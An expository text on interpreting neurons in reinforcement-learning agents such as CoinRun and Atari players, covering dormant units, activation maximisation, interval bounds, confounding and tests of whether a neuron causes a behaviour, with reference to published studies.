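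*Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (Norton, 2026) reports an extreme case in Atari agents that process the screen with convolutional layers whose random weights never change. The first trained layer has 64 units, but only 3 to 8 of them were live in agents that played Pong at an expert level. A researcher who picked a unit from that layer at random would choose a dead one roughly nine times out of ten.

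Norton explains dead units geometrically. Each screen gives the layer a list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point, and a ReLU unit is on only for points on one side of a boundary. Most of a Pong screen is a bright background that never changes, so the points form a tight group far from zero, and a randomly placed boundary usually misses the whole group. When Norton subtracted the average screen from every screen, 59 to 63 units stayed alive, compared with 3 to 6 otherwise. The game and the random layers were the same in both cases, so the dead units are little evidence of what Pong requires. The networks were small, and Norton found that convolutional layers trained in the usual way reduce the problem by themselves.

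A unit that is dead during play can still respond to other images. Suppose a unit outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(5 - x)$, and $x$ is between 9 and 11 on every real screen. The unit never activates in the game, but an unrestricted pixel search might find an image with $x = 2$, where the activation is 3. A unit can also be active on every real screen if its input never crosses the threshold. Such a unit may still carry information, but a search for a real frame that switches it off will fail.

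Dormant neurons are more common in some layers than in others. Sokar and Castro (2025), in *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that they made up a large share of the dense layers but were rare in the convolutional layers of Atari agents with layers four times the usual width. Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025), in *Impoola*, also found them concentrated in the dense layer after the convolutional layers, in agents trained on Procgen games. The second convolutional layer in these agents had a high share too, so dormant neurons can be common in early layers as well.

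Neurons that rarely fire can look dormant in a small sample. Sokar and colleagues scored neurons on batches of 64 frames. A neuron that fires on one frame in 1,000 would be inactive on all 64 about 94% of the time. Batches of 32 to 1,024 frames gave roughly the same share of dormant neurons, which suggests that few neurons in their agents fired that rarely. Still, someone studying a single neuron can easily check a million frames. Optimisation would be especially useful for finding an input that activates a rarely firing neuron, because the neuron might respond to a danger that a skilled agent almost always avoids.

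The score is less suitable for neurons without a ReLU. A tanh neuron stuck at −0.9 has a high score although it never changes, so its standard deviation across frames is a better test. *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* reports that low activation is also misleading in networks with normalisation or several parallel branches, and proposes measuring the gradient of the training loss at each neuron instead. This is meant to show whether a neuron can still learn, not whether an input can change its activation.

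Dormant neurons are weak evidence about how good an agent is. Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that in a grid world the number of dead units correlated with changes in reward as the environment shifted. Once they controlled for weight and gradient sizes, the number no longer predicted reward in the training environments, though it did in new ones. According to a survey, *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it is unclear whether dormant neurons cause learning problems or merely accompany them. Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, found that dormant neurons did not accumulate in networks trained by evolution, and suspect that gradient-based training causes the accumulation. Whether a neuron is dormant may therefore have more to do with how the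 agent learned than with the game.

### When the generator is at fault

If the search adjusts a latent vector, the generator may be unable to produce an input that drives the neuron. To test this, one can pass the recorded frames with the highest activations through the encoder and decoder, then measure the neuron again. If its value falls from 0.8 to 0.1, the generator has lost something the neuron responds to. If it stays at 0.8, the generator can produce a suitable frame, so a search that ended at 0.2 either got stuck or had too strong a penalty on unusual latent vectors. Restarting the search from the encoded frame with a weaker penalty would help to tell which.

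Rupprecht and colleagues' test, in which the agent plays from reconstructed frames, is too coarse for a single neuron, because the neuron could lose its input without changing the agent's score much.

When the inputs come from generated rollouts, the agent's skill can also keep a neuron from activating, as in the earlier example of the chasm. Replacing a few of the agent's actions with random ones would show whether its skill is the obstacle. This would not reveal omissions in the simulator, such as CoinRun's missing background images, because no choice of actions can restore them.

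### Proving that a value is out of reach

Failed searches can never prove that a value is impossible, but interval bounds sometimes can. The method starts with the lowest and highest value of each input and calculates limits for one layer at a time. If a neuron's pre-activation is $z = \sum_j w_j x_j + b$ and each $x_j$ lies between $l_j$ and $u_j$, then

$$z_{\max} = b + \sum_{w_j > 0} w_j u_j + \sum_{w_j < 0} w_j l_j.$$

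Swapping $u_j$ and $l_j$ gives the minimum. ReLU and tanh never decrease, so applying them to both limits gives the limits of the neuron's output. These are the input limits for the next layer.

For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 - 0.5)$, the highest pre-activation is $1 - 0 - 0.5 = 0.5$ and the lowest is $0 - 1 - 0.5 = -1.5$. The output therefore lies between 0 and 0.5, so a search for an output of 0.6 must fail, even with more starts or a better optimiser. If the highest pre-activation had been negative, the calculation would have proved that the neuron is off for every permitted input.

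The bound is exact here because the input $(1, 0)$ reaches it. In deeper networks, bounds become loose because the method ignores how neurons depend on each other. Let $a = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $b = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$, and let a neuron in the next layer compute $a + b$. Both $a$ and $b$ can reach 1, so the bound on their sum is 2. But they are never positive together, so the true maximum is 1. Later layers compute their bounds from ones that are already too wide. If each layer doubled the excess, five layers would multiply it by 32.

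Splitting the input ranges tightens the bound. In this example, dividing the square of possible inputs into four equal squares and bounding each separately gives the correct maximum of 1. But a CoinRun frame has 12,288 numbers, and halving the range of every one would create $2^{12{,}288}$ cases. Researchers can split only a few ranges, and the resulting bound for a deep neuron may be too high to rule out any value of interest.

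Bounds over all permitted pixel values also differ from bounds over real game states. If no image can produce a value, no CoinRun frame can either, but a value that some image produces may still be impossible in the game. The neuron imagined earlier reaches 0.95 on a patch of static but never exceeds 0.3 in the game. A valid upper bound over all images must be at least 0.95, so it can't show that 0.5 is impossible in play.

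One could instead calculate bounds over a range of latent vectors, which would exclude most static. But those bounds would apply to the frames the generator can produce, which may differ from the frames in the game, and the decoder's layers would loosen the bounds.

The highest recorded value gives a lower limit on the neuron's maximum, and the interval bound gives an upper limit. If these are 0.3 and 4.1, the true maximum could be anywhere between them. More recordings can at least show that higher values are rare. If the neuron stays below 0.3 throughout 10,000 independently generated levels, we can be about 95% confident that it exceeds 0.3 in fewer than 3 out of 10,000 levels. This holds only for the policy that produced the recordings, so recordings of weaker or partly random agents are also useful.

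### When the value rises but the sample is unreadable

Researchers studying the convolutional CoinRun agent tried unusually hard to get readable samples from a pixel search. Their first-layer images were comparable to those from an image classifier, but a deeper hidden layer gave only the clouds of colour mentioned earlier.

They tried larger and smaller random shifts. They also added a penalty on first-layer activations, because the images tended to contain extreme colours near the middle. This shrank the extreme region, but the images remained unreadable. They also changed the target, for example by looking for an image whose activations pointed in the same direction as a reference image's.

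They then tried to give the agent more varied visual experience. They retrained it on a version of CoinRun with randomly generated graphics for its characters and objects, added noise to the frames, and briefly tried training on images designed to fool the network. None of this noticeably improved the samples.

Recorded frames worked much better for the same hidden layer. Patches from the frames with the strongest activations showed coins, buzzsaws, steps, the ends of platforms and the edges of boxes. These patches were for directions, but most of the directions put nearly all their weight on a single channel. The layer did have readable features, so the clouds of colour were a failure of the search method.

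### Three explanations for unreadable samples

The CoinRun researchers attribute the clouds to visual shortcuts. An agent can solve the game by responding to small configurations of pixels, and these responses work on the frames it encounters but are unpredictable on other images. A search over all possible images will usually end on an image unlike those frames that triggers one of these unpredictable responses.

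Errors in real play make this plausible. In one level, the value output jumped from 95% to 98% for a single timestep because a curved yellow-brown shape next to a wall activated the network as a coin would. In another, it fell from 94% to 85% when the grey-blue character, crouching against a mottled background, registered as a buzzsaw. Influence on the value output was also highly concentrated. In one frame, ten combinations of position and channel accounted for more than 80% of it.

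If narrow visual experience causes the problem, one might have expected randomly generated graphics to help. The researchers reply that an agent can solve even the modified game using small pixel patterns. That may be true, but it makes the explanation harder to test, because if the images don't improve, one can always say the game was still too simple.

Rupprecht and colleagues attribute the meaningless samples to features that are too simple for a pixel search to reconstruct a scene from. The two explanations overlap, since both assume that the agent has learned little about how the game looks. But a simple feature can still be predictable. A neuron that detects a small bright square should respond to that square on any background, and the search should return a recognisable square even if the rest of the image is empty. Samples that show only clouds of colour are therefore better explained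 by unpredictable shortcuts than by simple features.

Mixed selectivity, by contrast, could make a sample unreadable even if every part of the frame were realistic.

Three tests could distinguish the explanations:

| Test | Simple feature | Visual shortcut | Mixed selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort recorded frames by activation | Top frames share a small pattern | Top frames share an object or pattern | Top frames form unrelated groups |
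| Paste the pattern onto random backgrounds | Response stays similar | Response changes unpredictably | Response may depend on the other features |
| Restrict the search to realistic frames | The same pattern appears in varied scenes | Samples become readable | Samples remain mixed or differ between starts |

No single test is decisive. For example, a neuron that relied on one shortcut for coins and another for buzzsaws would match two columns.

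For the hidden layer of the convolutional agent, shortcuts are a more likely explanation than mixed selectivity, because many of the strongest recorded examples for a direction shared a clear subject. In later layers, the same researchers saw what seemed to be mixtures of combinations of objects, which they found hard to decipher even with recorded frames, so mixed selectivity is more likely there.

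The memory neurons of Sharkey and colleagues' agent are a less certain case. Their generator kept the search close to realistic play, so responses to strange images are a less likely cause of the unclear rollouts. Blurry frames could explain them, as could neurons that track something not visible in any frame. The most useful next step would be to sort recorded rollouts by each neuron's activation. If the recordings with the highest activation were clear and the optimised rollouts were not, the simulator or the search would be the likely cause.

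An unreadable sample can also be accurate. The CoinRun researchers trained one agent on only 100 levels. It completed 99.96% of those but about 62% of new ones, and its features focused on irrelevant objects in the background. The researchers suspected that it had memorised how long each level lasts. A faithful sample for one of its neurons might show a seemingly meaningless patch of scenery because the neuron uses that patch to recognise the level. Poor performance on new levels would be a warning sign of this.

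### Which failures concern the neuron

When a search fails because of a flat gradient, a poor local optimum or an inadequate generator, the failure is almost no evidence about the neuron's role. The neuron may respond strongly to an input that the search could not find or the generator could not produce. A proven bound on the neuron's activation is evidence about the neuron itself, and so is inactivity across a large and varied set of recordings, although only the bound rules out exceptions. A generated sample that makes no sense is evidence about the neuron only if the recorded inputs that activate it most make no sense either. Even then, the viewer may have missed what those inputs have in common.

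A neuron whose value stays constant throughout play can't help the agent tell one situation from another, however large its outgoing weights are. Later layers may still depend on it as a fixed offset.

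## What it means when a neuron is driven successfully

If a search finds an input that drives a neuron to an activation of 3, anyone can confirm the result by running the agent's network on that input. But the search doesn't show how often the neuron reaches 3 in play, which other inputs produce that activation, or whether it affects what the agent does.

### A buzzsaw, a coin and a jump

Suppose two numbers between 0 and 1 describe a CoinRun scene: $a$ is how clearly a buzzsaw is ahead, and $b$ is how clearly a coin is visible. A hidden neuron and the agent's score for jumping are

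$$h = \max(0,\ 2a + 2b - 1), \qquad J = 4a + 0.1h - 2,$$

and the agent jumps when $J$ is above 0. The first four rows below change only the scene, and the last two also overwrite the neuron's value.

| Scene | $h$ | $J$ |
|---|---|---|
| Empty ($a = b = 0$) | 0 | −2 |
| Buzzsaw only | 1 | 2.1 |
| Coin only | 1 | −1.9 |
| Buzzsaw and coin | 3 | 2.3 |
| Empty, setting $h$ to 3 | 3 | −1.7 |
| Buzzsaw and coin, holding $h$ at 0 | 0 | 2 |

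A search that maximises $h$ returns the scene with both objects. Compared with the empty scene, the neuron rises from 0 to 3, the score rises from −2 to 2.3, and the agent jumps. Only 0.3 of the 4.3 increase in score passes through the neuron. The other 4 comes from the term $4a$, which stands for every other route from the buzzsaw to the score. The last two rows confirm that the neuron doesn't trigger the jump. Setting it to 3 in an empty scene doesn't make the agent jump, and holding it at 0 in the optimised scene doesn't stop the jump.

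The sample is also a poor guide to what makes the agent jump. Where the neuron is active, its gradient with respect to $(a, b)$ is $(2, 2)$, so the search adds the coin as quickly as the buzzsaw. But the gradient of the jump score is $(4.2, 0.2)$, so the buzzsaw affects it 21 times as much as the coin does.

Knowing a neuron's activation is not always enough to predict the agent's action. The neuron's activation is $h = 1$ both for a buzzsaw alone and for a coin alone, but the agent jumps only for the buzzsaw.

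Minimising the neuron is even less informative. Every scene with $a + b \le 0.5$ gives $h = 0$, and these scenes make up one eighth of all combinations of $a$ and $b$. The jump score ranges from −2 to 0 across them, so we can infer little about the others from the one the search happens to return.

In this example, setting the neuron and holding it give the same answer, 0.3, because its contribution is added to the rest of the score. The answers would differ if the score were $J = ah - 2$. Setting $h$ to 3 in an empty scene would then change nothing, while holding it at 0 in the optimised scene would lower the score by 3.

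### Confounding between the sample and the neuron

In the example, the buzzsaw is a confounder. It raises both the neuron's activation and the jump score, so the two rise together even if neither affects the other. Every optimised sample carries this risk, because it also changes the activations of other neurons.

Déletang and colleagues demonstrated confounding in an experiment that involved a reward rather than a neuron. They trained an agent in a T-shaped maze where the type of floor, grass or sand, always matched the side the reward was on. When the reward was on the left, the agent went left 99.6% of the time. When the researchers chose the reward's side independently of the floor, the figure fell to 53.6%, close to chance, because the agent was following the floor. A second agent, trained on every combination of floor and reward, went left 99.6% of the time in both tests. Observing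 the two agents only in mazes where the floor matched the reward's side would not have distinguished them.

Replaying an optimised sample has the same limitation as watching the agent in those ordinary mazes, because the neuron's high value always occurs together with the rest of the scene. Overwriting the neuron's value changes it without changing the scene.

Confounding can also hide an effect. Suppose the jump score were $J = 3a - h - 2$. It would be −2 for both the empty scene and the optimised one, so the sample would seem to have no influence on jumping. But the neuron lowers the score by 3 while the buzzsaw raises it by 3 through other routes. Déletang and colleagues measured something similar in a room where a door sometimes blocked the way to a reward. One of their agents collected the key mainly when the door was closed. Overall, it reached the reward slightly less often with the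 door closed than open (96.0% against 99.5%). But they estimated that, along the path through picking up the key, closing the door raised the chance of reward by 23 percentage points.

Researchers can reduce the confounding during the search by penalising changes in other neurons. Suppose another neuron, $g$, equals $a$ and carries the buzzsaw's direct influence on jumping. Maximising $h$ while keeping $g$ at 0 produces an input with only a coin. $h$ then rises by only 1, instead of 3, but the jump score rises by 0.1, which is exactly $h$'s contribution. In a real agent, it will usually be impossible to find an input that changes one neuron and no others, so the penalty helps but can't replace an intervention.

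### Networks altered so that the images mislead

The optimised image may not show what the neuron detects. This problem is separate from confounding, which affects the inference from the neuron to behaviour. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) altered image classifiers so that activation maximisation would return misleading images.

In their first method, they took a unit $F$ that responds to feathers and a unit $D$ that responds to doughnuts. They added a small classifier, $E$, that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for images produced at any stage of an optimisation. They then built a new unit $A$ from two intermediate ones, which one can write as

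$$B = \mathrm{ReLU}(D - kE), \quad C = \mathrm{ReLU}(F - k(1 - E)), \quad A = B + C,$$

where $k$ is a very large number. For a photograph, $E$ is 1, so $B$ is off and $A$ responds to feathers. During a search, $E$ is 0, so $C$ is off and $A$ behaves like the doughnut unit. The search returns a doughnut although the unit ignores doughnuts in photographs. The researchers did this to every unit in the network's last layer, and its accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

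Their second method needs no classifier. It adds a term to each unit that is zero unless the activation exceeds what natural images produce. Optimised images usually exceed that level, so the added term dominates the optimisation. All 512 units in one layer then gave nearly identical images, and the network's accuracy did not change.

Sabotage of this kind is unlikely in a research agent, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that the scenario may rarely be plausible. But the second method relies on a gap between natural and optimised activations that exists even without sabotage. In an agent, this is the gap between a neuron's reachable range and the values a search can produce. Stopping the search at the highest value seen in recorded play would probably have avoided the second method, though not the first.

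### How unaltered networks process optimised images

Geirhos and colleagues also checked a normal network. If an optimised image for the class "cat" shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units as photographs of cats on its way through the layers. For each layer, they measured the correlation between the activations from different images. One can express their result as

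$$s = \frac{r_{\text{opt}} - r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{diff}}},$$

where $r_{\text{opt}}$ compares optimised images with photographs of the same class, $r_{\text{same}}$ compares photographs of one class with each other, and $r_{\text{diff}}$ compares photographs of different classes. A score of 1 means that the optimised cat is processed like a real cat, and 0 means that it resembles a real cat no more than a photograph of an aeroplane does.

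The score was near 0 in the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Some difference in early layers is harmless, since an optimised image may have odd colours and no background. The low scores in the middle layers are more worrying, because those layers are supposed to respond to parts of objects. The researchers recommend using optimised images to explore a network, not to confirm claims about it.

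The experiment used one method on the final layer of one classifier, so it doesn't show what the score would be for an agent. It would be easy to repeat the test on an agent, with frames from recorded play that strongly activate the chosen neuron replacing the cat photographs, and frames that leave it inactive replacing the aeroplanes. Samples from a generator should score higher than samples from a pixel search, because they look more like the game.

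### What a maximum and a minimum can tell us

For a neuron that is a plain weighted sum, the earlier section on preferred inputs showed that the best input of a given length determines the response to every other input. This no longer holds when the search may use any pixel values between 0 and 1. Take two neurons,

$$h = 3a + b, \qquad h' = a + 3b.$$

Both $h$ and $h'$ have their maximum, 4, at $(1, 1)$ and their minimum, 0, at $(0, 0)$, so perfect searches would return the same samples and activations for each. But when only a buzzsaw is present, $h$ is 3, which is closer to its maximum, and $h'$ is 1, which is closer to its minimum.

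Geirhos and colleagues prove general limits on how well a neuron's response to a new input can be predicted from its extremes. Guessing the midpoint between the neuron's lowest and highest values gives an error of at most half the range. No rule for using the two optimised images can guarantee a smaller error, even for someone who knows that the function is a neural network. Nor can any rule guarantee a correct prediction of whether a new input will bring the neuron closer to its maximum or its minimum. Among the types of function they considered, a guarantee exists only for very restricted ones, such as constants and straight-line functions of a single input.

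These worst-case results show that, for any given rule, there is some network on which it fails. Such failures may be much less common in the networks that training produces, so measurements are needed to establish how misleading optimised images are in practice.

### How well people predict activations

The most direct measurement is to show people optimised images and ask them to predict what the neuron will respond to. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues showed participants two photographs and asked which one strongly activated a particular channel of an image classifier. As a guide, participants also saw either images optimised for that channel or photographs that activated it strongly or weakly.

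The ten participants in the first experiment were right 82% of the time with optimised images, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. With photographs they were right 92% of the time and answered almost four seconds faster. A second experiment with 23 people found no significant difference between experts and laypeople. When participants saw just one image that activated the channel, accuracy fell to 65% for an optimised image and 73% for a photograph. Choosing channels whose optimised images looked especially clear did not help significantly.

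Participants were also tested on photographs, which might give photographs an unfair advantage. This still seems the right comparison for an agent, because the aim is usually to predict what a neuron does in the real game.

Supporters of optimised images could also reply that the images' main strength is separating causes from correlations. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski et al., 2021) tested this with 323 online participants and two experts. Each trial used two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit, with a square hiding a different part of each copy. Participants chose the copy they thought still activated the unit more. If optimised images isolate what causes the activation, people who have seen them should be able to tell which part matters.

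People who saw optimised images were right about 67% of the time. Those who saw natural photographs instead did just as well, and those who saw no reference images still got 60%. Always choosing the copy in which the main object remained more visible would have scored 63%. Optimised images therefore gave some causal information, but no more than ordinary examples did. Hiding a fixed square is a crude intervention, so a finer one might reveal an advantage for optimised images.

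Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the largest study, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, which covers 767 units in nine networks, with over 1,900 participants. They found that photographs were more helpful than optimised images in every network where they compared the two. Newer and larger networks were no easier to understand than one from almost a decade earlier. In two of the networks, they made the task slightly harder by testing people on images at the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very highest, and accuracy with optimised images dropped almost to chance.

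That last result matters for agents because a neuron's activation is moderate for most of the game. An optimised sample may help a viewer recognise the rare frames that activate the neuron most but be nearly useless for the rest. However, all three studies used image classifiers, and a rollout might give viewers clues that a still image can't.

### Newer ways of making the images

Geirhos and colleagues suggest either abandoning activation maximisation or building networks whose structure makes the images reliable. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) take the first approach in *VITAL*. They collect the image patches that most activate a hidden neuron, then optimise a new image so that its activations in earlier layers have the same distribution as those of the patches.

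To compare distributions, they sort the activations and match them by rank. Suppose a channel has activations of 5, 1 and 3 at three positions of the generated image, and 2, 0 and 1 at three positions of a real one. The highest generated value, 5, gets the highest real value, 2, as its target. The target for 3 is 1, and the target for 1 is 0. The loss is the average squared difference,

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\left[(5-2)^2 + (3-1)^2 + (1-0)^2\right] \approx 4.7,$$

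and its gradient pushes all three values down. An image full of repeated patterns would have too many high activations and so a large loss.

The researchers also weight each activation by its estimated relevance to the target neuron. Photographs of birds often contain grass, so a neuron for beaks may be active when other channels are responding to grass. Without the weights, the matching would add grass to the generated image. The researchers report that people found their images easier to understand than those from earlier methods, although complex spatial arrangements remained difficult.

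Images made this way should do better on the check of how a network processes them, but partly because the method pulls the activations of earlier layers towards natural ones. Another drawback for agents is that the reference patches come from recordings, so the method is unlikely to reveal a response to a danger that a skilled agent never meets.

*SALVE* (2025) maximises the activation of sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons, as *ContextBench* did for language models. These features may be clearer targets, but knowing a feature's maximum, like knowing a neuron's, doesn't show how it behaves on other inputs.

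### What went wrong with saliency maps

A similar problem has already arisen with saliency maps in research on agents. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that rested on such maps. In 40 of these claims, researchers used the map to explain what the agent had learned or why it behaved as it did. Only 3 of the 46 came with further experimental evidence.

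Some of the claims could not be tested. One said that an agent had noticed a diver in the game but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. No observation could clearly count against this, because nobody had said what the agent would do differently if it had understood. A caption such as "this neuron is worried about buzzsaws" has the same problem.

Atrey and colleagues propose that researchers state which objects are salient, what representation the agent has learned, and what behaviour results. They tried this on a well-known claim about Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. Agents often seem to aim for a tunnel through the bricks, and the saliency map is bright there. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, the bright region should have followed the tunnel when the researchers moved the bricks sideways. But the region grew fainter when they moved the bricks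 left and brighter when they moved them right, so the map depended on where the tunnel was.

In Amidar, a maze game, the agent's saliency map highlighted the score display. The researchers changed the displayed score in four ways while the agent played. The agent's performance fell by different amounts, but the maps barely changed. Nearly the same map was therefore compatible with quite different behaviour, much as the same activation was in the buzzsaw and coin example.

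They also warn against "fat-hand" interventions, which change more than the researcher intended. Using an optimised sample to raise one neuron's activation is one, because it replaces the whole scene.

### Testing a claim about behaviour

For an optimised sample, a testable claim would name the content of the sample, the neuron and the expected effect on behaviour. For example: "Buzzsaws ahead of the character raise neuron 40, and holding neuron 40 at its ordinary value will make the agent jump over them at least 20 percentage points less often." The following test could support or refute it:

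1. Run the search from several starts and group the samples by what they show.
2. Write down the predicted effect, including its size and the situations in which it should be absent.
3. Rebuild each kind of sample in the real game and check that the neuron reaches a similar value.
4. Play it again while holding the neuron at its ordinary value.
5. Do the same with randomly chosen neurons.
6. Repeat the comparison on natural frames where the neuron is equally active.

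For neuron 2 in the CoinRun agent, the surviving slides cover only part of the first step.

The third step needs the real game, because showing the agent the generated frames again would only repeat any errors in the generator. Atrey and colleagues used a version of the Atari games that let them place each object directly, and a CoinRun researcher would have to edit the level's layout. If the neuron no longer reaches the same value there, the sample depended on something the game does not produce or the researcher failed to rebuild.

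The researcher also needs to define the ordinary value in the fourth step, because it affects the result. In the worked example, holding the neuron at its value for an empty scene lowers the jump score by 0.3. If coins are usually visible, its ordinary value is 1 and the drop is only 0.2. The average over comparable moments of play is a reasonable choice, provided the researcher makes it before seeing the results.

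Both versions should start from the same state and use the same random numbers, so that chance differences aren't mistaken for effects of the neuron. The simulator that Déletang and colleagues describe can rewind a run to any timestep and start a new branch from there.

The random neurons show how much damage any similar interference would do. They should come from the same layer as the target neuron, and the sample should move them about as many standard deviations from their ordinary values as it moves the target. Otherwise many may be dormant, and almost any active neuron would look special by comparison. With 19 controls, a neuron with no special role would have the largest effect of the 20 about 5% of the time.

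Suppose the agent jumps in 180 of 200 replays, in 120 when the researcher holds the target neuron fixed, and in 172 to 184 when the researcher holds the controls fixed instead. The target neuron then clearly contributes to jumping in these scenes. If holding it fixed on natural frames with equal activation also lowers the jump rate by about 30 percentage points, the effect doesn't depend on some peculiarity of the optimised sample. If the sample's activation is higher than any in the recordings, there are no such frames, and the researcher can test only a weaker claim about the natural frames that activate the neuron most.

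Other results would point to different conclusions:

| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The neuron stays low in the rebuilt scene | The search exploited the generator, or the rebuilt scene lacks something |
| The agent jumps, and holding the neuron changes nothing | Other neurons produce the jump or can compensate |
| Holding the neuron and holding the controls do equal damage | The agent is sensitive to interference in general |
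| The effect appears for the sample but not for natural frames | The neuron matters only in unusual scenes |

A researcher who tests 100 neurons this way should expect about five to pass the comparison with random neurons by chance. Repeating the test on new levels for the neurons that pass would remove most of these false positives. Choosing which neurons to test from optimised samples alone could miss important ones, such as Dai and colleagues' filter with the nearly black image.

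Atrey and colleagues caution that repeated interventions would not work well on recurrent agents, because the effects of one intervention can carry over into the next. Each replay should therefore start from a new episode or from a hidden state saved before any intervention.

An agent can also use its position as external memory. Déletang and colleagues trained an agent without internal memory to follow a cue at the start of a corridor, and it chose the correct end about 98% of the time or more by walking along one wall or the other, depending on the cue. When the researchers pushed it to the opposite wall, it was right at most 11% of the time, while an agent with internal memory was unaffected. If holding a memory neuron fixed leaves behaviour unchanged, moving the character as well would show whether its position was supplying the missing information.
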